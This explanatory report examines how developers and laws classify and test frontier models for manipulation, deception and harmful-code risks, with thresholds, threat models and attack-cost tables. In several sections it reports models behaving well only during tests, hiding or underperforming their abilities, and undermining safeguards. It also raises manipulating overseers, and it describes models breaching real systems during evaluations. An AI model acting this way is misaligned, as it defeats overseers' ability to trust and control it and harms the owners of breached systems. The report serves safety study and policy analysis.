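# Manipulation, Deception and Harmful Code as Catastrophic Risks of Frontier Language Models

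## What the categories mean and how models are tested before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability of its time. Developers and governments test such models before release for abilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale, including manipulating people, deceiving them, and writing code that attacks computers. These abilities are close to ordinary, useful skills. A language model that can write a good fundraising letter can probably write a good fraudulent one, and a model that finds security holes for a company to close can find the same holes for an attacker. Evaluators therefore have to work out how strong a skill is and how much it would add to what attackers can already do, not only whether it exists. To do this, they need fairly exact definitions.

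### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides persuasion into manipulation, which includes deception as a special case, and rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound argument. It does not count threats as persuasion. Some scholars would include them, and others use the word only for reasoned argument.

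El-Sayed and colleagues use the example of a fitness coach. A coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is persuading a client rationally. If the coach shames the client about their body, that is manipulation, because the coach is using shame to influence the client, who may not end up believing anything false. If the coach then invents a warning from a doctor, that is deception.

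Real coaches and chatbots mix rational persuasion with manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between the two is hard to maintain in practice. This makes testing difficult, because a person who changes their mind after a long chat has usually met both good arguments and tricks, and testers can't tell from the change of mind alone which of them worked.

One way round the problem is to count the tricks directly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep the same nested definitions and look for eight cues in a model's replies:

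- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Some of these involve a lie almost by definition, but a model can also use guilt and fear to manipulate someone who has all the facts right.

Sources also disagree somewhat about where the harm lies. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation harms a person by subverting their judgement, whatever the result, and they treat any bad result as a separate harm. Rational persuasion can also have bad results. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing about the child's allergy. The EU's AI Act is narrower and prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant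 harm. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a Google DeepMind post about the same research, also describes manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. A model that frightens someone into a sensible decision has therefore manipulated them under the researchers' definition, but arguably not under King's.

### Deceiving for an attacker, and deceiving the developer

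The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a machine. A model that gets a date wrong misinforms its user without deceiving anyone, and whether a model can intend anything is an unsettled philosophical question. Often the question doesn't need an answer. For example, when a criminal has a model write messages in a bank's name, the criminal intends the deception and uses the model's skill to carry it out.

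The problem is different when a model misleads its own users or developers without being asked to, for instance by behaving well only during tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes misuse, where a person uses a model's abilities to cause harm, from misalignment, where the model uses them harmfully without any such person. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's set of rules for severe risks, makes the same distinction. It places harmful manipulation under misuse and a model's ability to get around basic oversight under misalignment, with a separate threshold and remedies.

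The two problems also require different evidence. An evaluator can test whether a model could help a fraudster by asking it to help and judging the result. Testing whether a model deceives its developers requires watching what it does unprompted across many situations, and Shevlane and colleagues expected tests of this sort to be the hardest to build. If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, its scores on fraud and hacking also become less reliable.

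### Phishing, harmful code and insecure code

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up access, money or information. Official definitions differ in emphasis. Most of those in the *phishing* entry of the glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, focus on tricking people into disclosing sensitive information. MITRE ATT&CK's *Phishing* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, focuses on gaining access to victims' systems and is listed under "Initial Access", the stage at which an intruder first gets in. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person, company or industry.

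Phishing combines all three categories to break into a machine. In a single email, an attacker can use a false identity, manipulate the recipient with an appeal to urgency, and attach a file that runs malicious code. An evaluator who tests only a model's social skills or only its programming will miss part of this attack.

Harmful code is code written to attack, damage or gain unauthorised access to computer systems. NIST calls it malicious code and defines it in several ways, most of which require that someone intends the software to do something unauthorised that harms a system or its data. Viruses, worms and spyware are examples.

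Insecure code is flawed by accident. A programmer asks for a web form, gets one that works, and doesn't notice that an attacker could abuse it. This is common even with recent models. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, gave 32 models 119 programming tasks in which security mattered but the instructions never mentioned it. They tested whether each program did its job and whether it withstood an input designed to exploit the likely mistake. Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. One typical mistake was to copy a user's message into a log file without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

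Those figures don't measure whether a model will write a virus on request, so a high score for secure programming is no evidence that it will refuse. Shevlane and colleagues worried about an intermediate case, a coding assistant that plants subtle bugs for someone to exploit later. The resulting program could look exactly like ordinary sloppy work, since only the purpose behind the bugs makes it harmful code.

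### One fraudulent email

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email that impersonates a company's payroll office and sends staff to a fake login page. Evaluators can ask several quite different questions about this request.

Capability is what the model can do when someone tries to get it to. A model that refuses to write the email may still be capable of it, since a different wording might work. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing time and extra training that bring out a model's full ability. Propensity is how often the model does something under given instructions. If it writes the email in 4 out of 100 attempts, its propensity is 4% for that wording, but it may be much higher for another.

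Efficacy is how far the attempt changes what people believe or do. If the email goes to 1,000 employees and 80 of them log in, its efficacy is 8%. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their success, so evaluators have to measure both frequency and efficacy.

Uplift is the improvement over what the attacker could do without the model. If the attacker's own email would have caught 50 people and the model's catches 80, the model has added 30. Uplift can also be saved labour. A model whose emails catch no more people than the attacker's own may still let one person do the work of many. The amount of uplift depends on the baseline. Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model adds relative to a world without generative AI. If the baseline is instead an attacker who already has a rival model of equal skill, the same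 email might give no uplift.

Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access, that stop people from misusing an ability the model has. They don't remove the ability, so developers also guard the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights may be able to remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring.

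### The order of release testing

Developers follow roughly the same process before releasing a model, though the details differ. Google DeepMind's framework is a good example. The company starts by choosing the risk areas in which a model might plausibly contribute to severe harm. These are currently weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a group that combines misalignment with the use of AI to speed up AI research.

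For each area, staff write threat models, which describe who would cause harm, by what steps, and which step the language model makes easier. In the payroll case, a criminal group needs a list of employees, a believable message, a fake page and a way to turn stolen passwords into money. If the language model helps only with the message, the added risk depends on whether the message was what had been holding the criminals back.

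The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it commits to extra safeguards. Google DeepMind calls this a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and defines it as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the path the threat model describes. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to warn it that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The gap between the two thresholds is a safety margin, and if progress reduces it, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

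Evaluators then test the model with the kinds of tools and computing time that real users would add. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff, with outside experts if needed, estimate as a separate step how close it is to the CCL. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". That seems right for a young science, but it means two careful teams could interpret the same scores differently.

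The final step is deciding whether to release the model. A model that reaches no threshold in a risk area is considered acceptable for release in that area. If a model reaches a misuse CCL, the company builds safeguards, tests them, and writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before the company releases the model to the public. After release, the company may need to do a new assessment for a substantially stronger version of the model, and it may reopen the old assessment if it receives reports of misuse.

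### Where the categories came from

This way of testing dates from about 2023. Developers already measured properties such as bias, toxicity and truthfulness. In May of that year, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and various research organisations proposed adding tests for extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities had separate entries for cyber-offence, deception, and persuasion and manipulation. Only a few such tests existed at the time. OpenAI and outside testers had tried GPT-4 on cybersecurity tasks before its release, and Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

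In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) turned the idea into company rules with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had levels from low to critical, and OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. It put tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion. A model about as persuasive as typical human writing would rate medium, partly because it would significantly help ordinary scammers and spear phishers. OpenAI also mentioned phishing in its reasoning about the medium level for cybersecurity, so phishing fell under both categories from the start.

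Google DeepMind's first test programme followed in March 2024. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) tried out tests on the company's Gemini models in five areas, one covering persuasion and deception and another cybersecurity. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. Google DeepMind (2025) did not add a separate threshold for manipulation until September 2025, five months after OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. Google DeepMind still labels the threshold exploratory.

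## Deciding whether a capability counts as a catastrophic risk

In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, while Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. Whether an ability belongs on such a list depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe and what other criteria the ability must meet before a developer commits to testing for it. Companies and legislatures have set these criteria differently.

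### How much harm is a catastrophe

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals only with "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety measures for smaller harms.

California's legislature chose much lower figures. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk under the act is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or in destroying or damaging property worth more than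 $1 billion. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

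If a criminal asks a model for a cyberattack program and then launches it personally, the damage seems to fall outside the definition, however large it is, because a human is in charge throughout. The legislature mentions AI-enabled hacking among the malicious uses that worry it, so it may not have intended this gap. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", so a model that ran a billion-dollar fraud by itself would count. The definition also excludes information that a person could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model.

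New York has adopted California's figures. Its RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. An amendment removed the ban and replaced the definition with one that matches California's almost word for word (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

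OpenAI now uses both scales. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. That framework uses a figure of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

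NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. That is ten times the figure in the state laws and at most a twentieth of the figure in the Preparedness Framework. A similar attack carried out by a model without supervision would probably count as a catastrophe under California's law, but it would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's older framework.

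The figures also cover only deaths, injuries and money. When Shevlane and colleagues proposed tests for extreme risks in 2023, they included social and political disruption on a comparable scale. Under the figures alone, using a model to steal an election counts as a catastrophe only if it leads to enough deaths, injuries or financial losses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* could still count such a case, because it gives the figures only as examples of severe harm.

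### OpenAI's five criteria

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required a risk to meet five criteria before adding it to its main list as a "Tracked Category", so size alone is not enough. The company tests for these risks at every major release and prepares safeguards in advance. It credits an earlier framework from Meta with informing the list.

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area" that frontier AI makes possible.
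2. **Measurable.** Evaluators can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. **Severe.** The area contains a plausible threat model that would end in severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
4. **Net new.** The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with tools that don't include frontier AI, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI explains "as described" with the words "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
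5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI has not published a verdict on each criterion for each ability, so the results have to come from applying its wording to particular cases. Mass political persuasion, phishing and the writing of working exploits come out quite differently. (An exploit is code that uses a security flaw to make a system do something its owner doesn't allow.)

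| Criterion | Mass political persuasion | Phishing | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes, by a long path | Passes as the way into a larger attack | Passes |
| Measurable | Fails at present | Passes in part | Passes |
| Severe | Passes only if deaths or huge losses follow | Fails for ordinary fraud | Passes on forecast damage |
| Net new | Passes on scale and cost | Passes on scale and cost | Passes on scale, cost and who can do it |
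| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually fails | Fails for ordinary fraud | Passes |

**Mass political persuasion.** Suppose a small group uses a model to hold millions of private conversations with voters, each tailored to the person, to turn one community against another. A path from there to thousands of deaths is easy to describe, since hatred has led to massacres before. But every step depends on the decisions of many people, whom other groups are also trying to influence.

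This makes measurement the main difficulty. Testers can measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion, but OpenAI asks for tests that track the severe harm itself. It's hard to see how anyone could use a shift of a few points on an opinion scale to estimate the probability of a riot. Persuasion also usually fails the last criterion, because it tends to work slowly enough for opponents to reply. One exception is when a false report that a candidate has died spreads on the morning of an election, since a correction the next day comes too late.

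Most phishing steals modest sums from many victims. Each victim feels the loss at once, but the total builds up over months, which gives banks and employers time to block payments and reset passwords. To reach OpenAI's dollar figure, a gang would need to commit fraud on a scale that would be very hard to hide.

The result changes when phishing is the first step of a larger attack. An email that gets an attacker into an electricity company's network can contribute to severe harm, which can be immediate. Evaluators can measure how many people such an email fools, but they learn little from this about what the attacker could do once inside. Phishing therefore makes more sense as part of the cyberattack category than as its own category, and OpenAI more or less treats it this way. One of its lesser categories, for models that can carry out long attacks without direction, includes "successful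 social engineering attacks when needed" (social engineering means tricking people into helping an intruder).

OpenAI's threat model for working exploits is fairly direct. Someone acting alone could use a model to break into military or industrial systems, or a model could remove the shortage of skilled labour that now limits the number of attacks. Testing is easier too, because an exploit either works on the target or doesn't. A destructive attack can do its damage within hours, before most victims have installed a fix.

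This ability already exists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write exploits for them with no human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, its highest level for cybersecurity. The severe harm is still a forecast, but the severity criterion requires only a plausible threat model.

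The net new criterion does little to separate these cases. Propaganda, scam emails and exploits all existed in 2021, so a strict reading would exclude all three. The wording about scale, actor and cost lets exploits qualify, but it lets persuasion qualify too, because in 2021 a single amateur couldn't have attacked hundreds of hardened systems or held a million tailored conversations. Anyone who wants to include hacking but not persuasion has to rely on the other criteria, mainly measurability and speed.

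### Where companies and laws put each ability

The main frameworks and laws treat the two areas as follows.

| Framework or law | Manipulation or persuasion | Harmful code and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Outside the framework | Tracked, with two thresholds |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Covered as "exploratory", with no levels defined | Three levels |
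| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | One exploratory threshold | One threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024 version) | No threshold; Anthropic considered the ability too poorly understood | Under study, with no formal threshold |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025 version) | No category of its own | Covered, including fraud and scams on a very large scale |
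| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025 version) | No category of its own | Covered as a form of malicious use |
| EU, General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | One of four named risks | One of four named risks |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Omitted, apart from fraud by an unsupervised model | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| New York, amended RAISE Act (2026) | Same as California | Same as California |

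Both state laws therefore omit persuasion from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it can comply without testing for mass manipulation. California may be slow to reconsider, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act could use its annual reports to propose adding persuasion. The reports start in 2028 and must include any changes the office recommends to the law.

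The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, names harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four risks and describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples.

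The return of manipulation was only partial. OpenAI defines three levels of ability for cyber offence, gives examples of each, and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. It defines no levels for manipulation, and admits that it is still at an early stage in working out how to assess the risk. So a developer can cover manipulation in its framework and still have no test result that would change its decision about a release.

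Google DeepMind is more specific. It has a threshold that a model could in principle reach, although it warns that it may change this threshold substantially. In April 2026 the company also introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. It set these levels for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation or cyberattacks. A model that could help someone do significant but not severe harm through manipulation would therefore not reach any threshold in the framework.

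Deceiving the developer is usually classified separately. Two of OpenAI's "Research Categories", which are abilities that it studies but doesn't yet track, concern models that perform below their real ability in tests or undermine the safeguards placed on them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* puts the risk of a model planting hidden flaws in software under loss of control, not cyber offence. Under the state laws, if a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls outside a test, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it as a critical safety incident. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

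OpenAI's part of the comparison may soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described a broader approach that would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, but did not mention persuasion. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but it was still applying the existing thresholds when it put Astra at that level in September.

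### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI explained its removal of persuasion in a single paragraph of version 2. It wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, but did not specify which criterion they failed. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its own contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops standards for recording where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

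OpenAI would handle the remaining risks under its ordinary product rules. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) mentions limits on using the company's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI also investigates misuse, including influence operations.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society. But OpenAI's 2023 framework had defined a Critical level of persuasion, at which a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. He argued that no society could cope with such a model, even if it prepared in advance. He thought OpenAI should also remain responsible for the level below, High, and that the point of a preparedness framework is to track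 risks long before they become problems. He put OpenAI's reasoning to its o3 model, and the response described the reasoning as logically coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category.

Other reactions were milder. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, as saying that OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy with the update overall, though he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" on testing fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose.

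A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but o3's recommendation points to the least convincing part of OpenAI's case. The company created its Research Categories for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria. OpenAI says some of them "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured", which describes persuasion fairly well. It explained that it moved nuclear and radiological risks to this list because of the classified information and physical obstacles involved, but it gave no separate reason for leaving persuasion off both lists.

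The alternatives OpenAI offered don't replace a test either. A rule against political manipulation may stop some customers, but OpenAI can't learn from it whether next year's model will be much more manipulative than this year's. Labels that record a video's origin help people who come across a fake one, but they don't help someone being pressured by a chatbot in a private conversation.

OpenAI made a better argument a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which holds that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, which need accounts, audiences and a lot of repetition, because investigators can observe these only once people are using the product. It's less reasonable when someone has stolen the model and runs it privately, or when someone tries to manipulate one official over a few conversations,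 which could look like ordinary use.

### Whether manipulation belongs on the list

The case for including manipulation is stronger if it doesn't rest on elections. To swing a national vote, a model has to influence many people who also hear from journalists, friends and rival campaigns, but it might cause a disaster by influencing just one military officer, central banker or engineer with access to a power station. In such a case, a large effect on the right person would matter much more than a small average effect. The five criteria also apply differently here, because a bad decision by one of these people can have immediate and irreversible results.

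Manipulation can also make other attacks more dangerous. An intruder who can't break into a network may be able to persuade an employee to grant access, and a group trying to build a weapon needs to recruit people and deceive suppliers. If evaluators judge each ability separately, manipulation may not meet the threshold for severe harm, even though it supplies the missing step in an attack that does.

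A misaligned model might also manipulate people for its own ends. Many safeguards depend on people who read a model's outputs, investigate warnings and decide whether to shut it down. A model that could reliably manipulate these people would weaken several safeguards at once. OpenAI's categories for deception and undermining safeguards cover part of this risk, but a model could also pressure its overseers without telling them anything false.

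Scale makes manipulation by models more worrying. A model can hold a very large number of conversations at once, while a human manipulator can work on only a few people at a time and gets tired. Whoever runs the model can also try different approaches and keep the ones that work.

The first argument against counting manipulation as a catastrophic risk is that most of these scenarios are untested. Measured effects on people's beliefs are often modest, and an experiment in which a model changes someone's view of a policy is weak evidence of whether it could get an officer to disobey orders. People can also change their minds back or ask colleagues, and institutions protect important decisions with rules such as requiring two signatures. A high-stakes decision-maker is probably harder to manipulate than the average study participant, and has more people around who would notice.

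Google DeepMind accepts much of this but keeps its threshold, so its models still need to be tested for manipulation. It cites the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and the "viability of social defenses" as reasons against very costly security for manipulative models. It recommends the same protection against theft for these models as for those that reach its cyberattack and weapons thresholds, and reserves its stricter levels for models that greatly speed up AI research.

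This approach seems better, mainly because testing is a small burden compared with the harm it might help prevent. Its drawback is that a company's announcement that its model is below the manipulation threshold may reassure the public more than the tests justify. OpenAI's measurability criterion is meant to avoid this problem. The remedy is to publish the tests and be open about how uncertain they are. Dropping the subject would leave the public with even less information.

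### Whether harmful code belongs on the list

Developers disagree much less about cyberattacks, which is slightly odd given the historical record. If past harm were the test, cyberattacks would easily meet the state laws' dollar threshold but would not count as severe under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. No known cyberattack has killed people on a mass scale, and NotPetya, one of the most expensive ever, fell far short of the framework's threshold for damage.

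The argument for counting these capabilities as catastrophic risks is that models can now supply something past attackers lacked. NotPetya, for example, spread partly through an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked online, so the attackers didn't have to find the flaw themselves. If a model can produce exploits of similar quality on demand, attackers no longer have to wait for a leak, and groups without a government's resources can attempt attacks they couldn't have carried out before.

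Recent events have strengthened this argument. Axios reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but they show that the unsupervised cyberattack described in the California and New York laws could realistically happen, even when no criminal is involved.

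The main objection is that the same ability also protects people. A security team uses a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and to check that the repair holds. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges both the harm and the protection, and the company expects models to do most security work before long, including defending against other models. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI also argues that advanced cyber abilities won't stay within a few American companies for long, and calls for giving trusted defenders across society access to good tools. On this view, a developer that holds back a capable model may leave hospitals and water companies less protected when attackers get a similar one elsewhere.

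Treating cyber ability as a catastrophic risk can also delay training and raise computing costs. After the Hugging Face breach and the first evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

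These are good reasons to be careful about how a developer responds to a dangerous result, but they don't justify leaving the ability off the list, because listing it doesn't mean banning it. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Defenders also gain most if they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model, and a developer can arrange that head start only if it has tested for the ability before release.

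## Describing the path to harm and setting a threshold

After deciding to track an ability, such as hacking or manipulation, a developer needs a threat model and a capability threshold. The threat model describes how the ability could lead to severe harm, and the threshold specifies how good a model must be before the danger is real.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model should name the attacker, the target, the steps to harm, the step that limits the attacker today, and the language model's contribution. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier model developers, recommends that companies also specify the attack techniques and estimate the damage, so they can test their safeguards against concrete cases.

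For example, suppose a criminal gang wants to lock a hospital network's computers and demand a ransom. It has to study the network, prepare malicious software, get the software inside, spread it and collect the money. If nobody in the gang can write an exploit, a model that writes one makes the attack possible. If the gang instead lacks a safe way to collect the ransom, the same model adds very little. An intelligence agency already employs a limited number of people who write exploits, so the model would mainly let it attack more targets at once.

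*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) calls the gang's gain "capability uplift" and the agency's gain "throughput uplift". It also lists new threats from AI systems that operate on their own. An evaluator has to know which attacker the threat model covers, because a test result that is alarming if the attacker is the gang may hardly matter if it is the agency.

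The Google DeepMind researchers based their scenarios on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had recorded across more than 20 countries. Attackers had wanted help with tasks such as researching published flaws, adding encryption to malware and making fraudulent business emails more convincing. From this and other records, the researchers chose seven representative types of attack, preferring those that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. For phishing, one of the seven, they thought the main difficulties were gathering information about the target, creating the malicious attachment or link, and getting it to the victim.

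### Pricing a cyberattack

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from AI in cybersecurity is a collapse in the cost of attacks. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, which keeps many attackers out. The researchers compare their method to the way economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Evaluators can likewise track the cost of a fixed set of attacks as models improve.

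Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company used this idea in its threat modelling. The company took more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure, and divided each into seven phases. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase cost. The company then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

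To estimate the cost of each phase of an attack, Rodriguez and colleagues chose thirteen attacks since 2010, including NotPetya and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the days of work and direct spending that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers priced the days at a salary of $500,000 and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck. Weaponization (preparing the malicious software and other tools) made up about 36% of the cost on average, and reconnaissance (studying the target) about 19%.

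This example uses invented costs that roughly follow these averages. The whole attack costs 100 units without AI. One model cuts the cost of the two most expensive phases by 80%, and another fully automates exploitation but doesn't help with any other phase.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Cost without AI | 80% off the two largest phases | Exploitation fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19 | 3.8 | 19 |
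| Weaponization | Prepares malicious software | 36 | 7.2 | 36 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Command and control | Directs the infected machines | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **56** | **90** |

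Each total is the sum of every phase's cost multiplied by the share that AI does not remove. The first model does its two phases only partly, but it saves 44 units because those phases originally cost 55. The second does its phase perfectly but saves only 10 units. With the first model, an attacker who could afford 56 attacks can now afford 100. Actions on objectives become the new bottleneck, at about 30% of the remaining cost. Even if the first model reduced the cost of its two phases to zero, the attack would still cost 45 units.

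An evaluator can use these figures to decide what to test. Google DeepMind chose reconnaissance, making tools, using tools and staying hidden as the four skills for its main cyber test because it expects attackers to save resources by automating them. A team that tested only exploitation might see a model score highly but learn little about the cost of an attack.

However, the method has a serious weakness, because a phase that is easy for an expert can be impossible for everyone else. In the example, automating exploitation saves just 10 units, but if exploitation was the one thing a gang couldn't do, automating it makes the attack possible. Evaluators need to ask both how much a model would save skilled attackers and how many new attackers it might create. The experts based their estimates on someone with the skills of a Google security expert, so their figures show the first much better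 than the second.

The costs are also low compared with the damage. Weaponization averaged about $207,000 and most other phases averaged less than $50,000, while NotPetya did billions of dollars of harm. These costs are unlikely to deter a government that wants to carry out such an attack, so cheaper attacks probably matter more for smaller groups and for anyone who wants to attack many targets.

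With so few attacks, one unusual case can change the averages enough to alter which phase looks most important. The average cost of actions on objectives was $525,000, but only $16,500 after the researchers left out SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign. We also can't use past attacks to estimate the cost of an attack that no human team could have carried out, and Rodriguez and colleagues list such new threats among their concerns.

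### From a changed mind to severe harm

Google DeepMind's threat model for manipulation uses El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harms, which are damage to a person's judgement, and outcome harms, such as lost savings, injury, psychological distress or a weakened democracy.

Google DeepMind bases its threshold on outcomes, citing the "capability-focused nature" of its framework. It explains this only briefly, but the reasoning seems to be that the framework deals with what someone could achieve by misusing a model. A chatbot that tried to make every user feel guilty would cause process harm, but if nobody changed their mind or behaviour, it would be of no use to someone who wanted to cause a disaster. The drawback is that millions of small process harms could be a good reason to fix a model without bringing it any closer to the threshold.

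The path from a conversation to a severe outcome is much harder to quantify than the path of a cyberattack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group uses a model to talk to a million people and changes the minds of 50,000 more than it could have with leaflets. Perhaps one in 100 of them then acts on it, or perhaps one in 10,000, which gives anywhere from 5 to 500 people, and the damage depends on who they are. An experiment can estimate fairly well how many more minds the model changes, but nearly all of the uncertainty is in how many of those people act and how much damage they do.

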